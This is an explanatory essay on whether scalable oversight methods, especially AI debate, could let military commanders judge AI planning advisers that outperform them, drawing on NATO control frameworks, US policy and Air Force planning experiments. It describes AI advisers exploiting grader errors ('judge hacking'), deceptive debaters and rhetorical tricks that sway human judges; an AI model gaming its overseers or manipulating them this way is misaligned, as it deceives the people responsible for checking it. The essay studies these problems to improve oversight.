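# Whether scalable oversight could give commanders control over military AI that outperforms them

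## What a commander needs in order to control a better adviser

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI, usually with help from other AI. AI safety researchers developed the idea for a future when people can no longer check AI systems' work unaided. Armed forces now face an early version of that problem. Their staffs have begun to use AI advisers, which recommend a plan, target or assessment that a human must approve, and AI planners have already outperformed human planners in US Air Force experiments.

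Suppose a division must cross a river before dawn. Its adviser has compared three crossing sites and recommends the widest, which lies under high ground held by the enemy. The plan also sends the armoured reserve forty kilometres in the other direction. The commander has learned over twenty-five years to avoid both moves, but the adviser's plans have usually beaten the staff's in exercises. The commander has forty minutes to accept or reject this one, and can't easily tell whether it is a blunder, perhaps induced by false reports from the enemy, or is right for reasons nobody in the headquarters has grasped. Sound plans have baffled experienced officers before, including Ulysses Grant's at Vicksburg.

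### How a plan reaches the commander

Commanders rarely devise plans alone. The commander states the mission and its purpose, and a staff of specialists in intelligence, operations, supply and other fields develops several possible plans, called courses of action. Staff officers test each one against the enemy's likely responses, compare the results for speed, risk and expected losses, and brief the commander with a recommendation. The commander picks a course of action, changes it, or sends the staff back to work. Once the commander approves a plan, it is issued as orders, and the commander is answerable for what follows.

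Commanders have always relied on staff officers who know things they do not. But most generals have held staff posts themselves, know how staff estimates tend to go wrong, and can question an officer until the answer either makes sense or falls apart. This experience is less useful with an AI adviser that outperforms them. Its mistakes may not resemble human mistakes, and a fluent answer to a hard question is poor evidence that the AI is right when it argues better than the commander can follow. If the same AI drew up all the courses of action, the commander may also have much less choice than it seems.

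"Superhuman" means better than the best available human at a stated task, so an adviser can be superhuman at scheduling tanker aircraft but mediocre at guessing whether an opposing general is bluffing. One course of action usually depends on both. The commander may then be a better judge than the adviser of some parts of the plan and a worse judge of others, and nothing in the plan shows which parts are which.

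### Meaningful human control

Military researchers discuss this under the heading of meaningful human control. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, credit the campaign group Article 36 with popularising the phrase, which took hold in the debate over autonomous weapons. The two work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory and draw on a series of NATO studies. In one of the earlier ones, Boardman and a colleague described human control as the ability to make "timely, informed choices to influence AI-based systems" for the best operational outcome. That team divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. Applied to the river crossing, they come to roughly this:

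| Dimension of control | What it would mean for the division's commander |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Other workable courses of action exist, and the commander can order one |
| Ability to affect the system | The commander can make the adviser plan again under new limits, such as avoiding the high ground |
| Time | Forty minutes is long enough to take in the plan, decide, and change it |
| Understanding of the situation | The commander has an accurate enough picture of the river and of both forces |
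| Understanding of the system | The commander knows where the adviser's data came from, how good they are, and why the widest site came out ahead |
| Ability to predict | The commander can foresee how the adviser will behave under jamming, say, or when reports conflict |

A NATO research group known as HFM-330, after the alliance's Human Factors and Medicine panel, took these dimensions further. Its working description of control is that people can make informed choices in time to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not, including a later effect. NATO released the group's report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). The report's main addition is to treat control as something a whole organisation builds up over a system's life, from design through training to use, instead of as a feature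 of the machine. The group found no universal solution, but the summary in Nordic Defence Sector counts 17 possible methods, including design guidelines, measures of situational awareness and organisational training. The summary also describes a "bowtie" model that relates the individual user to the system, the organisation and society.

HFM-330 also drafted sample requirements that a defence ministry could write into a contract. As Boardman and McNeish reproduce them, a system must provide "[sufficient time]" and the information for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding. Each project fills in the bracketed terms and tests them on trained users. This is sensible for an ordinary system, but it is hard to see what anyone would write in the brackets for an adviser that plans better than its users. A tester can check whether an officer can repeat the adviser's reasons, but would need to know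 the right answer to check whether the officer can tell when those reasons are wrong.

Boardman and McNeish accept that a system's complexity, or the quantity of information, may exceed what people can process, and that prior or indirect control may then be the only feasible kind. Prior control means setting limits in advance, such as requiring every plan to leave the division with a reserve and keep any crossing within a given sector. Such limits rule out some disasters, but they also rule out some strange plans that would have worked, and they don't help the commander choose between two plans that both satisfy them.

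### What US policy requires

The central American text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the first version to 2012 and, as of March 2026, listed no revision later than January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests against adaptive enemies, data sources that relevant personnel can audit, and training that teaches commanders a system's limits. The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as a commentary in War on the Rocks notes. The commentary favors the term "judgment" over a human "in the loop" because the latter suggests continuous supervision, which even conventional weapons do not receive.

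The directive probably doesn't cover an adviser that only drafts plans, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader definition, under which software that fuses sensor data and selects targets is a weapon system in its own right. Even under that definition, a tool for comparing river crossings probably wouldn't count.

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive, with annual reviews to follow. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published proposals to tighten the directive's definitions. The memorandum keeps commanders responsible and accountable for the lawful use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment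 by Nguyen and Horowitz, notes that this places accountability inside the chain of command and not with outside regulators. In Congress, a bill published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law.

The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A staff can do this with a supply-forecasting tool that makes small errors every week. But when an AI adviser plans a river crossing, there is only one outcome, and the commander cannot monitor it until the division is already crossing. To correct a bad plan in time, someone has to recognise that it is bad before it is carried out.

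Military use of AI is changing faster than the rules that govern it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools for tactical decision-making. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's own tenets for responsible AI.

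Allied governments word the standard differently. The Cove, an Australian Army site, cites both the British "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In every version, the drafters assume that a person given time, information and authority can tell good advice from bad. That was a fair assumption with a human staff. But a commander with a superhuman adviser could have all six of the NATO dimensions to a respectable degree and still reject the better plan.

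### Four methods for a weaker judge

Scalable oversight is meant for cases where that assumption fails. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Each AI is meant to expose the other's false claims, so that following the argument is easier than finding the answer. Decomposition splits a question that is too hard to judge into smaller ones that a person or a weaker AI can judge. A commander who cannot assess the whole river crossing might still be able to check the speed of the current and the load that the bridging equipment will bear. In critique, one AI lists alleged flaws in another's answer, and the judge decides whether each is real and how much it matters. Weak-to-strong supervision trains a stronger model on the imperfect labels of a weaker supervisor. It succeeds to the extent that the stronger model learns what the supervisor intended without learning the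 supervisor's mistakes.

The timing of oversight matters as much as the method. Training-time oversight shapes the adviser before anyone uses it. Over a year, for example, experienced officers might grade thousands of supply plans from exercises while AI critics point out faults, and engineers train the adviser on the grades. Decision-time oversight examines one recommendation before anyone acts on it. For example, the division's commander might spend twenty of the forty minutes hearing a second AI argue against the widest crossing.

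Conditions for oversight differ greatly between training and decision time. Graders in training can take weeks, consult one another and run simulations to see how a plan turns out. Occasional careless grades do little harm, but a consistent error does a lot, because the adviser can learn to exploit it and win approval without being right, a failure known as judge hacking. At decision time, the commander has a single plan to judge, limited time, and possibly inputs that an enemy has tampered with. Weak-to-strong supervision is used in training, while the other three methods can be used at either stage. Boardman and McNeish cite Steven Umbrello's argument that control over design is more stringent than control during use, since a person watching a system may not understand why it behaves as it does. That favours oversight during training, but the commander at the river was not there for the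 training and cannot tell from the plan whether it worked.

### A test for restored control

Advice counts as good here if following it would serve the commander's aims better than what the commander would otherwise have done. A commander who always defers to the adviser accepts all its advice, good and bad, while one who always distrusts it rejects all of it. A method of oversight restores some control if it leads the commander to decide correctly, by accepting good advice or rejecting bad, more often than either habit would.

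That is harder than it sounds, and a little algebra shows why. Let *p* be the share of the adviser's plans that are good, *a* the share of good plans that the commander accepts, and *r* the share of bad plans that the commander rejects. The commander then decides correctly in *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r* of all cases. Deference scores *p* and distrust scores 1 − *p*. Oversight therefore beats deference only when

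(1 − *p*)*r* > *p*(1 − *a*),

which is to say when the bad plans it stops outnumber the good plans it throws away.

If 90% of an adviser's plans are good, a commander who approves every plan is right 90% of the time. A commander who accepts 90% of the good plans and catches 60% of the bad ones is right only 87% of the time. If the commander instead accepts 95% of the good plans and catches the same share of bad ones, the figure rises to 91.5%, which is better than approving everything. Commanders must judge plans more accurately as advisers improve. When 99% of plans are good, a commander who wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones has to catch 99% of the bad ones just to do as well as one who approves everything.

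Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equal, but in war some do more harm than others. If accepting a bad plan does five times as much harm as refusing a good one, the commander who was right only 87% of the time does much better than deference or distrust would. The expected harm per decision is 0.29, taking one refused good plan as the unit, against 0.50 for deference and 0.90 for distrust. An experiment that reports only accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The test is also hard to run in the field, because outside exercises and simulations nobody sees how the rejected plan would have gone, and *p* itself is a guess.

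Passing the test would show that a method had improved the commander's judgment. Formal authority, meaning the power to approve or refuse and the responsibility that comes with it, is separate from judgment. Law and the chain of command can secure it without AI research, and the American rules do this fairly well. But authority without judgment is close to what diplomats in the UN talks on autonomous weapons call nominal human control. Boardman and McNeish explain that under nominal control, a person sits in the process mainly to satisfy policy or to absorb the blame.

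A commander also needs steering, the ability to make the adviser pursue the commander's own aims. The White House memorandum uses a related term, "steerability", for shaping a system's internal behaviour toward given objectives. Suppose the adviser favours the widest site because it is fastest, while the commander would accept a four-hour delay to keep artillery fire away from a town on the far bank. Even if the commander can judge perfectly whether each plan will get the division across, that gives little control when every plan puts speed first. The commander could tell the adviser to spare the town, but may have no way to check that the new plan does.

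## The US Air Force experiments in which AI planners beat human planners

AI planners have already competed with military staff on problems smaller than the imaginary river crossing. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers built planning tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, worked through simulated combat. In the third experiment the best tool planned much faster than the staff and made far fewer mistakes. Using the two scores to calculate the effects of accepting and rejecting the tool's advice raises doubts about human review as a safeguard.

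### Three experiments in one year

The first experiment, in April, covered an early step in battle management, in which staff work out what a force could and should do about something on the battlefield, such as strike it, rescue it or deliver supplies to it. The organisers kept the scenarios unclassified so that companies could join, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. US and Canadian battle managers ran one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell to about a seventh and that the software generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Some of the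 gain may have come from practice, since the unaided run came first.

In DASH 2, held in July, six companies and one military team built tools to recommend which available weapon system should attack a given target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, and that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, again with accuracy on par with humans.

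That is about 300 solutions per problem. A battle manager who spent the whole hour reading one vendor's output would have had 0.6 seconds for each solution. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the systems ranked their solutions by the situation and the commander's intent, so a person would in practice choose from the top of a list the AI had ordered. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, expects AI to take on more of this work. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, he describes a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement in which the computer makes all the recommendations and sets their priority and sequence, and the human makes some final decisions.

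Some of the AI's DASH 2 plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, told reporters that September that the AI had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, against three in 16 minutes for the human staff, but that the AI's "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle. Claude gave the example of a plan that might match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

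Such errors seem to come in clusters. According to the official account, a single adjustment to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one fault caused at least two thirds of its invalid recommendations. Developers can fix such a fault once they find it, but until then the tool will probably repeat the mistake whenever the same conditions come up.

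DASH 3 followed in September, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain and another seven software teams. This time the task was to generate whole courses of action, including the refuelling, jamming, reconnaissance and other support that an attack needs. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems generated plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Human planners typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

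### What the 97% leaves out

The 97% figure is for one of the seven tools, and Henley gives no score for the others. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explained that the winning company's developers had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use beforehand. The same tool might score much lower if a headquarters fed it raw reports.

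The human planners' score of 48% also depends on the test conditions. Ohlund's team wanted the operators under stress and outside their normal training, and gave them an hour for problems that spanned air, sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum. Most knew only air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to work with unclassified approximations of the performance data they normally use. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but under pressure the operators, unlike the software, forgot or misremembered parts of it. The experiment is a fair test of who copes better with a lot of new material, which matters in war, but it does not establish that the tool is superhuman, because an experienced joint staff with its own data might have scored far above 48%.

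The simulation largely left out weather, so organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed or that aircraft would be late. A tool could handle all of those announcements and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, the kind of error that spoiled plans in DASH 2. Ohlund said the team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs, but a plan without hallucinations can still fail to account for cloud.

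It is also unclear how the assessors scored the plans. The call for bids, as BidNet Direct reproduces it, listed missed decision opportunities, speed, freedom from error and the operator's confidence as things to measure. Henley does not define "viable" or "tactically valid", or say how many plans either percentage is based on. Both terms sound like a minimum standard, and a viable plan can still be a poor choice, so the 97% is not quite *p*, the share of plans that would serve the commander better than the alternative. Generating courses of action is also one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

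The experiments of 2026 have not filled these gaps. In May the Air Force combined tools from all three sprints in a larger event called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* cites a captain who took part as saying that a team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was continuing and that early trends matched the previous gains in speed. The Air Force held another DASH in July, with a crew led by a Space Force officer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that showed operators and vendors each trial's progress in real time, but gives no rate of viable plans. Ohlund says future experiments will pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be closer to a commander's work, but plans for them would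 be much harder to score.

### When a human check makes the plans worse

If both DASH 3 figures hold in the field, 970 of every 1,000 plans from the best tool will be viable and 30 will be bad. Assume that a reviewer checks them all and flags 60% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones, the same rates assumed for the commander who was right 87% of the time. The reviewer would then flag 18 bad plans and 97 good ones.

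If human planners then redo all 115 plans and perform as they did in DASH 3, about 55 of the new plans will be viable. Adding the 873 good plans that passed review gives a total of 928, so the check lowers the share of viable plans from 97% to about 93%. Redoing the plans also takes about 36 hours, at 19 minutes each.

The reviewer is better than chance at spotting bad plans: about 16% of the flagged plans are bad, against 3% of the whole batch. The trouble lies in what replaces them. If *h* is the chance that a replacement is viable, review raises the total only when *h* is greater than the share of flagged plans that were good to begin with. In the earlier notation, where *a* is the share of good plans accepted and *r* the share of bad plans rejected, that means

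*h* > *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r*].

Here, 97 of the 115 flagged plans (84%) are good, while human planners produce good plans only 48% of the time. Replacing flagged plans with human ones therefore helps only if more than 52% of the flagged plans are bad, so a reviewer who catches 18 bad plans can raise at most 16 false alarms among 970 good plans, a rate of about 1.7%.

The same reviewer would be useful with a worse tool. If only 70% of the tool's plans were valid, as with the faulty tool in DASH 2, the reviewer would flag 180 bad plans and 70 good ones, and having humans replan those would raise the share of valid plans from 70% to 75%. A headquarters could therefore adopt human review for good reasons, see it work, and keep it after an upgrade to the tool has made the review harmful.

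Much depends on what happens to a flagged plan:

| What happens to the 115 flagged plans | Viable plans carried out | Bad plans carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews, so there are none | 970 | 30 |
| Humans replan them | 928 | 72 |
| The AI replans them, with errors as rare as before | 985 | 15 |
| The AI replans them and repeats each error | 970 | 30 |
| The commander drops them and does nothing | 873 | 12 |

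Sending flagged plans back to the AI looks like by far the best option if each new plan has an independent 97% chance of being viable. Any reviewer who does better than chance would then increase the total number of viable plans, and each new plan takes under a minute. The DASH 2 errors cast doubt on that assumption, because a tool that ignores cloud will ignore it again, and a second attempt then gains nothing. It would help if the reviewer could give the tool a specific fault to correct, such as cloud over the target, rather than a general sense that the plan looks wrong.

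The answer also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Dropping the flagged plans loses 97 good ones to stop 18 bad ones, which is worthwhile if a bad plan does more than 5.4 times the harm of a lost good one, as many would. A strike on the wrong building can easily be a hundred times worse than a missed opportunity, and a commander who fears that should accept a lot of false alarms. This doesn't justify having humans replan, because humans make bad plans too, and more of them. Replanning helps only if their bad plans do less damage than the AI's. If a failed human plan did no more harm than a missed opportunity, replanning would lose 42 good plans to stop 18 bad ones, which would be worthwhile if a bad AI plan did more than about 2.3 times the harm of a lost good one. The published DASH figures don't show how harmful the failures were, since "not viable" could cover both a tanker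 that arrives late and an attack on friendly troops.

More hopefully, people could repair the AI's plan instead of starting again. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on DASH, predicts in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working alone. The reviewer in this example would improve results only if more than 84% of the repaired plans were viable. That seems achievable when the fault is a badly chosen weapon. But the DASH 3 comparison that the Air Force published is between the best machine and the humans. Testing Frost's claim would also require a score for people working on the machine's plans.

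### How people responded to the advice

The operators in DASH 3 came to trust the tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation, and that this had increased the lieutenant's trust. According to Frost, operators at the events said they would love to have the tools tomorrow, which is understandable given how they scored without them. But operators who trust the tools more will accept more of their plans, both good and bad. Greater trust improves their decisions only if they remain wary of the bad plans. To show whether they do, the Air Force would have to report how confident operators were in the plans that turned out to be wrong.

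A group of experts in Washington was much slower to accept AI advice. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a simulation at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, in which China blockaded Taiwan. Specialists in technology and the region played the president's advisers. When the organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences, they immediately asked how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human experts. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI might slow decisions down, because leaders would spend time authenticating and interpreting its output.

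The assistant was imaginary, so the exercise could not test whether all those questions would have led to better choices. The participants also might not have stayed sceptical. One compared having an AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger there, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that a group under time pressure could defer to a system it believes is all-knowing.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team of staff officers could use Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of what they had seen in earlier games. Once allowed, the players immediately asked it for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it for thirty minutes before noticing. Even then, one member deferred to it, saying,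 "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Most proposals for oversight try to help humans detect bad plans, but in this case the team did detect the bad plan and at least one member still wanted to follow it.

In another exercise that month, a class of Army strategists used AI to help draft a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the AI brought up Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative AI, because of how it is designed, cannot reason its way to something that nothing in its inputs or training would lead it to consider. One omission by a 2024 model is weak evidence for such a general claim, and they call their own evidence anecdotal.

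Newer models make some of these inferences but miss most of them. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines its problem before proposing a course of action. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief, which an AI judge graded against requirements written by planning experts. The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of sixteen models, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner had to infer. The models did especially badly at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding. A typical brief also contained about four of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating a tentative judgement as fact.

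The benchmark includes no briefs by human staffs, so it can't show whether officers would do better, but it helps explain why a reviewer might struggle. By a rough count, 60% of the unmet requirements were omissions, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that an omission leaves no wrong sentence to detect. An officer reading such a brief has to know what should be there. The DASH tools started from a problem that someone else had already defined, so an AI could score well there and poorly on this benchmark, and a viable plan could still address the wrong problem.

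Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, wants to keep the uses of AI narrow for now. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that on a narrow task, operators still have a good intuition of what the results should look like and can second-guess the machine. That is sensible advice for an ordinary tool, but in the first two DASH experiments, which used narrow tasks, the software was only about as accurate as people. The best tool outperformed the operators in the third, where the organisers had them work outside their training and their intuition was a poor guide even to their own plans.

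## Debate: two AI advisers argue and a human decides

A reviewer who distrusts a plan without knowing what is wrong with it can do little except reject it or send it back. Debate is meant to give that reviewer a specific objection to weigh, raised by a second AI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

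### How a debate runs

In the simplest version, two AIs see the same question and each states an answer. They choose their own answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as to favour the AI that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each AI for winning. Irving and colleagues would let the trained AI answer without a debate, so theirs is a form of training-time oversight. A commander who listens to two AI advisers argue about a river crossing is using the same protocol at decision time.

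Suppose the first adviser recommends the widest site. The second adviser recommends the narrowest, where the bridge would be half as long and the enemy holds no high ground. A commander who stopped listening at this point would probably choose the narrowest. The first adviser replies that the banks there are too soft for tanks. The second adviser answers that engineers can lay metal trackway over the mud in an hour. The first adviser then says that the division's only trackway is on lorries sixty kilometres away and can't arrive before dawn. If the second adviser disputes this, the commander can call the engineers and ask where the lorries are.

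The commander has to check only that call. The advisers haven't mentioned air cover or the armoured reserve, and if both argued as well as possible, they didn't need to. The second adviser could have defended any site and raised any objection to the widest one, so if it rested its case on a bank that tanks can't climb, it presumably had no better argument. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can guess which of two professionals is stronger from the result of one game, without being able to judge the moves.

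### Why the truth should win

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim is true, each AI does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

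They also proved a theorem about how far a weak judge could reach. It replaces the human with a simple procedure, *H*, that runs in "polynomial time", meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, *H* can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI may offer a solution for *H* to check, *H* can also settle questions that are hard to solve but easy to check, as a completed sudoku is. In a debate over question *q*, the first AI wins with best play if

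∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

In words, there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is an answer, and so on until *H* accepts. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

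Suppose, for example, that an AI states how many primes there are below a billion, which is too many for a human judge to count. It must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opposing AI identifies which. The first AI then splits that half in the same way, and after about thirty rounds the two are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and check that number.

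The theorem assumes optimal play. If an opponent points to the wrong half, a false total survives, just as a bad plan for a crossing survives if an adviser overlooks the enemy's guns. The theorem also assumes that the judge is right about the last small claim, which decides the whole debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes the first assumption. In its protocols, the debater with the correct answer has the better expected score even with limited computing time. But no theorem can establish that human judges are good enough, and Irving and colleagues call their own result an analogy. Some arguments are also too tangled for an honest debater to unpick, a problem that arises again with decomposition.

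Irving and colleagues' first experiment used an image classifier as the judge. It identified handwritten digits from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, and 74.4% of the time if not. A commander would be wise to make both advisers commit to a plan before they argue.

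### What happened when people judged

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a commander with a single adviser is in what researchers call consultancy. In this setup, one AI argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as the comparison case for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They found that debate became more accurate with more skilled debaters, whereas consultancy became less accurate with more skilled consultants.

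In most of these experiments the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right in only 50% of cases. This makes consultancy easy to beat. A commander who always believes a good adviser is right as often as the adviser is. Beating consultancy therefore shows that debate helps judges tell true advocacy from false, but not that commanders would do better with debate than by deferring to a good adviser.

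Early results were good when the debaters could quote from a source text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people about short stories they had not read. These judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. The AIs had the story, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was right.

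*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine kinds of task. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it reliably beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When the debaters' only advantage was greater capability, debate helped little or not at all. An AI military adviser will often have both advantages, since it has read more reports than the commander and may reason better about them.

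Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how an adviser behaves. Under consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the AI had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Under debate, they accepted right answers slightly less often (lower *a*) and wrong answers much less often (higher *r*). That would improve decisions when the adviser is mediocre, but could worsen them when it is nearly always right.

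Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 online volunteers with no special expertise. The experiment used no hidden text. Each volunteer saw two statements about a scientific or technical development, such as exascale computing, and picked the one that seemed true. In the debate condition, they then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and picked again.

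Among the 92 people who judged an ordinary debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below 50% because the false statements were plausible and about half the judges already held a mistaken belief about the general topic. After the debate, 21% of the judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and 4% did the reverse. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

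Weaker AI judges improved little or got worse. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop was just short of statistical significance. So a headquarters could not safely save the commander's time by letting a weaker AI decide.

### How much a verdict is worth

With 92 judges, the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points, so their accuracy may be no better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The gain over the judges' first guesses is real, but a commander needs far more. Suppose an adviser's plans are good 97% of the time, and a commander judges debates as accurately as Carro's participants did, erring equally often on good and bad plans. If the commander follows the verdict of each debate, 57.6% of the decisions will be right, compared with 97% if the commander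 approves every plan.

A more careful commander would treat the verdict as one piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, if the judge's accuracy is *q*, a verdict against a plan divides the odds that the plan is good by *q*/(1 − *q*). At 57.6% accuracy, the verdict lowers the probability that the plan is good from 97% to 96%, which would hardly justify further checks. At the 88% that Khan's judges reached, the verdict lowers it to about 82%, enough to make a commander reconsider a dangerous plan.

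Acting only on confident verdicts helps somewhat. Among the pooled judgments from Carro's debate and group-discussion conditions, those with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the pool. Khan and colleagues got much better results in debates with quotations. When they discarded judgments made with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

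Judges can also be swayed by things unrelated to the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits, and 369 people each judged one. One AI accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and neither could invent evidence. In 64 of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick: padding, needless jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early framing meant to influence how judges read what followed.

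The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each trick alone seemed to move verdicts by 7 to 11 points, but the samples were too small to confirm the effect of any one trick. Only 30% of participants could say which side was using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may be less persuasive. They also told the AIs to use the tricks, so the study doesn't show whether a debater would learn them in training. But they didn't tailor the arguments to the judge, as an adviser that had worked with the same commander for a year could. Jargon would be especially hard to police in a headquarters, where everyone uses it.

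Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and some of the gap may be because one pair had harder mysteries. Having both sides submit their statements at the same time, as Carro and colleagues did, easily avoids any effect of speaking order.

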